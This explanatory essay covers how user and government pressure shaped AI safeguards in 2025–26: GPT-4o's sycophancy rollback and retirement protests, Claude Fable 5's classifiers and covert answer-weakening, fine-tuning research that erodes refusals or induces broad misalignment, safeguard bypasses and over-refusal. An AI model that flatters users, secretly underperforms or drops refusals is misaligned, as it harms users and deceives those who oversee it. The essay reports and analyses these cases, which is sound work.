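On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how users' approval contributed to this.

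During the later stages of training, the model writes answers, and OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The model learns to produce answers with a high combined score. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

An invented example shows how such a signal can change a model's behaviour. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the existing signals and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

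In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Changes to the model's memory and more recent data may also have contributed, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem before release, when some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Participants in the experiments on flattery described earlier also preferred the flattering chatbot.

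Once the update reached everyone, users complained publicly. Chief executive Sam Altman conceded that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Wccftech's *OpenAI pulls back ChatGPT update after users flag overly sycophantic behavior* reports. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI was also monitoring the model's behaviour, so it might have withdrawn the update without a protest, though perhaps less quickly.

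Here the protest restored a safeguard that customers' own ratings had helped to weaken. The ratings and the complaints don't necessarily contradict each other, since flattery may become irritating or worrying only after several days. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its forum. But neither the trial group nor the people who complained can be taken to represent the 500 million people who, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, used ChatGPT each week. Many may have liked the update or not noticed it.

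OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over such problems even when users reacted well. If it keeps that promise, customers' first impressions will have less influence over what it releases.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

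*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or a source of comfort, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. Almost 59% of posts fitted none of Lai's ten categories, and attachment appeared in about two-thirds of the rest. One user who ran a creative business called GPT-4o a partner and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow.

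Lai also examined whether losing the choice of model turned personal grievances into demands for rights. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The difference came almost entirely from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half of which also used the language of rights. Lai calls the loss of choice "a key catalyst" for collective protest, but these figures are weak evidence of causation, because someone who says a company forced a change on them is already close to saying that it violated their rights.

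Only 381 accounts wrote the posts in Lai's sample, and users who were indifferent to the change or welcomed it had little reason to use the hashtag. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), a study of 150 posts from the first two days, found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts but only 38% of the English ones. An English-only sample may therefore understate how attached the protesters were overall.

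### What the movement asked for

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the independent researcher Wu (2026) followed the protest through March 2026. The study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. That is about ten posts per account, so prolific users weigh heavily in its percentages. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute.

Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% wanted to keep or regain GPT-4o. About 21% opposed changes to the model's behaviour, a category that includes safety measures. OpenAI had confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Some protesters were therefore objecting to a safeguard as well as to the loss of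 a product. Their number is uncertain because the category also covers changes with no safety purpose, and Wu had not yet checked the classification of demands against human judgment.

### Whether GPT-4o was warmer or safer

Many protesters said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about mental health and companionship. They ran each conversation five times with each of three OpenAI models, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

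| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The models' empathy scores did not differ significantly, but their scores for recognising crises and avoiding harmful advice did. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding harmful advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

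These results don't show that the protesters imagined the change. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, not the model that most subscribers received in place of GPT-4o. Keeman and Keeman also ran the test through OpenAI's API, which developers use to access its models. Wu notes that the API's latest dated version of GPT-4o is from November 2024, so they may have tested an older version than the one ChatGPT users missed. Most empathy scores were close to the maximum, which makes a difference in warmth or tone hard to detect. No human experts checked the scores, and one of the researchers founded the company that owns the scoring tool.

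The test nevertheless gives some reason to think that the August protest reduced users' safety. The restored GPT-4o may have been worse at detecting when subscribers were in danger, though perhaps more cautious with advice. OpenAI had also said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. By late September, however, OpenAI had added a safeguard that could send the most sensitive conversations to another model.

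### Why the protest failed in 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, according to Wu, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Posting was at least as heavy as in the first protest, so its volume can't explain the different outcome.

OpenAI had far less to lose by retiring GPT-4o in 2026 than in August 2025, when it withdrew what had been the default model until that day, without warning, and could not know how many subscribers would leave. By January, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That could still be 450,000 people, if half of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users in early 2026 used it on a given day. The percentage also makes demand look weaker than it was, because The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*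 (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, still only about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so.

OpenAI had also met some of the earlier demands. It said the August feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over the models' warmth and enthusiasm. Users who mainly wanted a friendlier tone could get it from a newer model, so the people who continued the protest were those most attached to GPT-4o itself.

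These people had little bargaining power. Only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another provider, and Lai found few accounts of people switching in the first protest. No competitor could offer GPT-4o, so most protesters complained rather than leaving. Some may have cancelled without posting about it, and neither study measured cancellations.

Naito argues that users' attachment to a model makes later safety changes politically or commercially damaging for the provider. The quick reversal in August fits that argument, while the retirement suggests that a provider can reduce the damage by waiting for most users to move on. But the retirement doesn't show that OpenAI would have resisted the same pressure for the sake of safety, because OpenAI's announcement cited low usage and improvements in newer models, not any danger from GPT-4o.

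Business and education customers kept GPT-4o in customised versions of ChatGPT for seven more weeks, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date developers lose access to the model through the API.

量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that the campaign was still active in October 2026, when a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This would satisfy users without requiring OpenAI to keep running the model. But anyone could then run a copy without the switching OpenAI had introduced for sensitive conversations, and OpenAI could never withdraw the weights.

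Users have since had longer to prepare for some retirements. In May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3. GPT-4o users had received 15 days' notice. Fans still complained when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November, calling its replacement inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

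## Professional users' demands for fewer blocks, custom filters and fine-tuning

Professional users want safeguards to stop interrupting their work, whereas the people who missed GPT-4o mostly wanted a familiar model back. A biologist or security engineer can often point to a harmless task that a safeguard blocked. A provider can respond by narrowing the safeguard for everyone, letting customers adjust it, or exempting users it has vetted.

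### Fable 5's launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average is a poor guide to a biologist's experience, because the biology and chemistry classifier rerouted most requests on those subjects.

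Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. One reason for the wider filter was an exercise described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Only three specialized in plant disease, but two of the other three produced plans that beat all the specialists' plans on scientific quality and feasibility. The result suggests that the model can supply scarce expertise, although there were only six teams and the task was to protect crops, not to build a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but admitted that this was much less clear than for earlier models.

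Anthropic also knew that the filter was too broad. It later explained that refining the filter first would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Much of the overblocking therefore resulted from the choice to release sooner, and Anthropic didn't consider most of the blocked questions dangerous.

The rerouting drew immediate complaints. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

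### The hidden limit

The angriest complaints were about a restriction that users couldn't see. When Fable 5 detected a request about building frontier models, such as one for help with training infrastructure, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

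Researchers were still worried despite the small number. If a model may be secretly limiting its help, anyone who works on AI has reason to doubt every poor answer it gives them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the suspicion that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others.

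Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 would speed up competitors who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. It was uncertain how serious that risk was. The restriction also protects Anthropic's business, and its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, so outsiders cannot easily separate the two motives.

Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and began making the limit visible, with flagged requests going to Opus 4.8 like the others. Its explanation, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, was that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice disappears, so the filter has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard, it said, can be narrower and produce very few false alarms. Anthropic warned that users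 might now see more false alarms.

Willison had wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether, but the protest only made the company more open about it. The restriction still covers a narrow set of tasks, including distributed training infrastructure and the design of AI chips, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its filters refuse before the model answers, to make probing more expensive, so customers can be charged for legitimate requests that are refused by mistake. It applies these charges to biology, distillation and frontier-model requests, where it says false alarms are rarest.

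### How the boundary moved

Anthropic revised Fable's safeguards repeatedly over the summer, and not always in customers' favour.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Published effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| 11 June | Hidden limit made visible | More false alarms expected |
| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | One known bypass blocked over 99% of the time, with more false alarms in coding |
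| Early August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | New cybersecurity classifier, released with Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session |

Anthropic explains the biology change with a diagram that orders requests from clearly benign, through very likely benign and "dual-use", to clearly harmful. Dual-use requests could serve either medicine or a weapon. The classifier blocks the harmful and dual-use requests. Anthropic deliberately has it also block a strip of probably harmless requests next to the dual-use ones, and calls this strip a safety margin.

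At launch the margin was so wide that it covered almost all of biology. To narrow it, Anthropic rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should block, describing many harmless uses in detail. It asked experts for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and teach biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model was still unsuitable for professional drug development. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, a newer model than the one that received them at launch.

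Changes to the cybersecurity filter were less straightforward. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it suspended the model for everyone. It found that several weaker models could do the same and described the work as routine defence. Even so, it trained a stricter classifier to block the technique before bringing the model back on 1 July.

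Two months later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that anyone could use the new model to find vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. By September, then, the public had access to much of what the government had objected to in June. For those weeks in June and July, the government's objection had outweighed the annoyance of paying customers. Customers had wanted the change, but Anthropic had also already doubted that the blocked work was dangerous.

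Anthropic measured the 60% figure against the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which may include July's stricter classifier, so part of the gain may only reverse that change. Some requests also no longer count as false alarms because Anthropic changed the rule, not because the classifier became more accurate.

Customer demand probably influenced the order and speed of this loosening more than the decision to do it. Anthropic had promised at launch, before most of the complaints, to narrow the filters as soon as it could. It later presented the September changes as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards.

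### Whether more dangerous requests get through

As the earlier classifier example showed, a filter that blocks less may be more accurate or merely looser, and the 85% figure alone is not enough to tell which happened here. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use biology, but it did not publish a miss rate alongside the 85%. In August it described the figure as the fall in all biology fallbacks, but in September as the fall in false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions. Even if the September description were exact, the figure would not measure how the classifier handles dangerous requests.

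Narrowing the margin raises some concern because it leaves less room for error. The margin catches requests that the classifier misjudges. It also protects against weak attempts to trick the filter, since a trick that moves the boundary slightly lets through only harmless material. Better training can make up for a narrower margin, but users would not notice if it didn't.

There is more evidence for cybersecurity. Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. They found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also describes a wider safety margin than before, because the new model is more capable, even though the filter interrupts people less often.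 Because these tests measure how well the filter resists skilled attackers, they don't show whether it misses more in everyday use.

The model's own training may have become slightly more permissive. Without the classifiers, the version released in September gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and rarely refused harmless ones. Safety instructions on Anthropic's website improved the results. Because the test covered the usage policy broadly, not just weapons, nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the published evidence whether dangerous biology requests succeed more often.

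### Filters that customers adjust themselves

A single standard for what to block will be wrong for many of a model's millions of users. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, gives business customers some control over what is blocked. A filter separate from the model rates the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in each request and answer as safe, low, medium or high. It normally blocks content rated medium or high.

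According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, customers could tighten the filter to block low-severity content as well, or loosen it to block only high-severity content, without Microsoft's approval. They needed approval to switch off a category, to have the filter label content without blocking it, or to opt out of the stored logs and human review that Microsoft used to look for abuse.

A school might choose the strictest setting, while a company that sorts violent posts for a social network needs the model to read them and would have to use another provider if the filter blocked them. By approving a looser filter for that company, Microsoft keeps it as a customer without loosening the default for everyone else, and the approval process leaves a record of who asked for what and why. The customer takes on more responsibility for what its own users see, though those users may never learn that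 it chose a looser filter.

Adjustable settings suit these four categories because the harm depends heavily on the audience. A lawyer may need a description of a stabbing that might be wrong for a child. Instructions for growing a pathogen are about equally dangerous whichever company's account receives them, so a provider has less reason to let customers change whether they are blocked. Fable's customers cannot change what the classifier blocks, but they can decide what happens after a block, such as whether the conversation pauses or switches to Opus automatically.

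Changing a filter also does not change the model's trained refusals. If a customer switches off Azure's violence filter, the model itself may still refuse a request for violent content.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can change those refusals because it continues training a finished model on a customer's own examples. A company might use it to teach a model its house style or the format of its insurance claims, and may unintentionally remove a safeguard in the process.

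Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer doesn't intend it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave it harmful requests. The model complied with about one in twenty before the training and nearly a third afterwards. Deliberately training it on just ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, removed most of its refusals.

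Later work suggests why harmless examples can do this. A chatbot writes one word or word fragment at a time, based on what came before. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response. A model usually goes on to refuse after opening with "I cannot" and to help after opening with "Sure, here is". Almost every answer in a customer's training set opens by helping, so fine-tuning makes that kind of opening more likely, even for requests the model should decline. When the researchers limited how much fine-tuning could change the opening words, the models kept more of their refusals and still learned the customer's task.

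Screening customers' data for dangerous content has limits, because examples with nothing objectionable in them can also weaken a model's refusals. *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that training on just 100 such examples, selected from ordinary datasets as the most unusual for the model, weakened refusals severely.

Fine-tuning can also change behavior other than refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave disturbing answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, for example by arguing that AI should enslave humans, a subject the training data didn't cover. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer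 security class.

Providers have responded by adding checks and limiting access. OpenAI began screening customers' training data when it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, and later added safety tests of the finished model. Anthropic opened only a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, to fine-tuning through Amazon's cloud in 2024. Testing the finished model is more useful than screening the data because it can detect damage from data that looks harmless.

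A separate classifier adds protection because a customer's fine-tuning doesn't alter it. But a customer allowed both to fine-tune a model and to switch off its filter could end up with neither the model's trained safeguards nor the classifier, and a provider that approves each request separately may overlook the combination. Anyone can do both without permission when a model's weights are public.

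### Access for people the provider has checked

Vetted access relaxes some safeguards for known specialists while keeping the general limits for everyone else. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which covers defensive security work, began with reduced safeguards on certain Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, among the models the program now covers. A Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes safeguards for biology and leaves all others on.

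OpenAI has similar arrangements. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program, announced in February 2026, lets individuals verify their identity and companies apply for access for whole teams. In 2025 it introduced a special access program for life-science institutions, which must explain their purpose and their safety controls.

A hypothetical example shows the appeal of vetting users. Suppose 100,000 people want help with virology and 10 of them want to make a weapon. Blocking the subject stops all 10 but also 99,990 others, while opening it to everyone lets all 10 through. If vetting admits 20,000 people, including one of the 10, then 19,999 honest users get help and nine dangerous ones are still blocked. The provider also knows who its vetted users are, which should deter some misuse and help investigators when misuse does occur.

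But the one who passes may be the most dangerous of the 10. People with a laboratory, a doctorate and an employer are the easiest to approve and the best placed to use what they learn. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. That scientist would presumably have passed any credential check. Criminals can also steal an approved user's login, and Anthropic reports that some misuse of its models has involved stolen business credentials. An identity check at enrolment cannot catch this, so a provider has to keep monitoring vetted accounts. Specialists who handle confidential data may also object to this monitoring.

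The example also leaves 79,991 honest people without access, likely including students, independent researchers, small companies and scientists abroad. At the September launch, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic was working with the US government to admit others, including foreign partners. Attackers target organisations outside the US too, and a hospital in Kenya needs secure software as much as one in Ohio. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, cybersecurity experts warned that the government's June restrictions could backfire because attackers and defenders use the same tools. This argument is weaker against vetted access, which admits some defenders.

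Vetting is also slow. In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to gain access within weeks, but in August it had only just enrolled its first participants and still limited biologists and chemists to Opus models. Once the program grows, specialists outside it could lose influence, because the large laboratories and companies whose complaints a provider takes most seriously will have the access they need. Providers would then face less pressure to weaken the public filter, but small laboratories would have fewer allies when it wrongly blocks their work.

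Anthropic has partly worked around the problem in cybersecurity with Claude Security, a product available to all its enterprise customers. It uses the restricted model Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. Customers get much of the model's benefit without being able to give it their own instructions.

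## The US military's demand to use AI models for any lawful purpose

Providers relaxed their rules for the US military before they offered vetted access to biologists and security engineers. OpenAI banned military uses of its models until 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Meta prohibited military use of its Llama models but made an exception in November 2024 for US national security agencies and their contractors. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

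US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. Judge Rita Lin included these details in the undisputed facts of Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

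Military demand was probably one reason for the new policies, but not the only one. Google and Meta argued that democracies needed to stay ahead of their rivals in AI. OpenAI, Meta and Google also changed their policies before the largest contracts, so they may have been looking for military customers rather than giving in to them.

In July 2025, the Pentagon chose Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI agents for national security work, with each company's contract worth up to $200 million (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). These sums are small for the providers. At its maximum, Anthropic's two-year agreement would pay $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of the company's $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

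### Safeguards in the military's version of Claude

Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The monitoring in Claude Gov only gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic can't see. The monitoring can't block anything, unlike the filters on the commercial version of Claude.

Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person's approval. But Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing these limits and can't see how the military uses the model, so the Pentagon could break them without Anthropic noticing. The limits still have some value, because many officials will follow a contract they have signed, and an employee who learns of a breach can report it.

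The technical safeguards caused some trouble for at least one government agency. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). After a complaint about over-refusal, Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the solution. A complaint is often enough to resolve over-refusal for business customers too.

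### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on lethal weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to control them and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on mass surveillance partly on technical grounds too, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Better models could eventually resolve his concerns about reliability,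 but not his concern about the law.

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an any-lawful-use clause in every contract for AI services, not just Anthropic's. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and described Anthropic's concerns as "understandable". But he said that many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

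Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods and services for national defence. Lin later pointed out that these threats don't fit together well, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

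The two sides were closer than their public statements suggested. According to Bloomberg Government's source, the Pentagon offered terms that included some of Anthropic's proposed language, but Anthropic thought the department could still set the limits aside when it considered that necessary. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

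The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network.

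### What the different terms would permit

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected principles much like Anthropic's. It prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required "human responsibility for the use of force". A few days later, after a backlash that included the consumer boycott described earlier, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on stronger language about surveillance. Altman conceded that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*.

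Two hypothetical uses show how the terms differ. In one, the Pentagon buys the phone location records of a million Americans from a data broker and asks a model to identify who attended a protest. In the other, a model on a drone chooses a target and attacks it without anyone approving the strike. The table gives a plain reading of the published wording, but government lawyers might read some of it differently.

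| Terms | Tracking Americans with purchased data | Attack without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful |
| Anthropic's two limits | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| OpenAI, 27 February | Unclear, because the contract named only "private information" | Unclear, because a commander could be responsible without approving each strike |
| OpenAI, March amendment | Prohibited if deliberate | No reported change |

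An any-lawful-use clause protects people only as well as the law does, and the government's lawyers usually decide first what the law allows. Pentagon policy on weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department wrote that policy and can revise it. If it loosened the policy, the clause would allow the new uses immediately, whereas Anthropic's limits would change only if Anthropic agreed.

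The March amendment closed an important gap by covering personal information that the government buys. It prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, but because of words such as "deliberate", it may not cover data about Americans that the military collects while watching foreigners. None of these limits protects foreigners from surveillance. The two sides had not formally signed the amendment when Axios reported it.

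Altman also said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use OpenAI's services under the contract. Serving them would require "a follow-on modification". The contract therefore excludes the agencies most involved in surveillance for now, but OpenAI and the Pentagon could add them later without a new law.

OpenAI argued that its deal had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. Its models would run only on cloud networks, and OpenAI employees with security clearances would work with government staff. The cloud requirement makes it harder to use the models on a drone that has to keep operating after it loses its connection. OpenAI therefore seems to have accepted weaker wording on autonomous weapons than Anthropic wanted, but kept more ways to check how its models are used.

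Amodei dismissed these protections as "safety theater" in a message to employees that the press later published. He was criticising a competitor that had just won a contract his own company had lost, and outsiders can't inspect the classified systems to see who was right. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* concludes that OpenAI's deal, as drafted, permits any use the government considers legal.

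### A request for "minimal refusal rates"

An any-lawful-use clause changes what a customer is allowed to do with a model, but the model may still refuse requests. The Pentagon apparently wanted fewer refusals too. The Intercept used a freedom-of-information lawsuit to obtain a document that expanded OpenAI's 2025 contract. It described "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

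OpenAI said that this was an early draft from the Pentagon, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract did not contain it. The Pentagon said the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and a Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later and eventually said that it was not the final version.

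A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of the contract with the same number as the disputed one, although a draft and a final version can share a number. The government blacked out all the text under the same heading in the 27 February update. The released document is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse, but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply them.

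The request may be partly reasonable, because some questions that are suspicious from an anonymous member of the public are routine for a soldier. ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes, so it would be useless to an officer lawfully planning one. But the published definition did not specify which requests the models should still decline. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards".

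A better specification would set separate limits on how often the model refuses legitimate military requests and how often it complies with unlawful ones, such as an order to target civilians.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March under two laws. The older one, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and filed both on 9 March.

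| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic and made the block permanent |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

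Neither San Francisco ruling forces the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. In the March order, Lin (2026) expressly left the Pentagon free to switch to other providers by lawful means. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit in April weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges interfering with military purchasing during a war. The United States had attacked Iran the day after the break with Anthropic.

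In August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no fair chance to respond. The timing of the Pentagon's concerns was important evidence. The department had accepted Anthropic's limits for about two years, during which it gave the company a high-level security clearance. The case file did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the negotiations, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close here".

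Lin also examined Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not dispute this. Government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. But the military tests each new model before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

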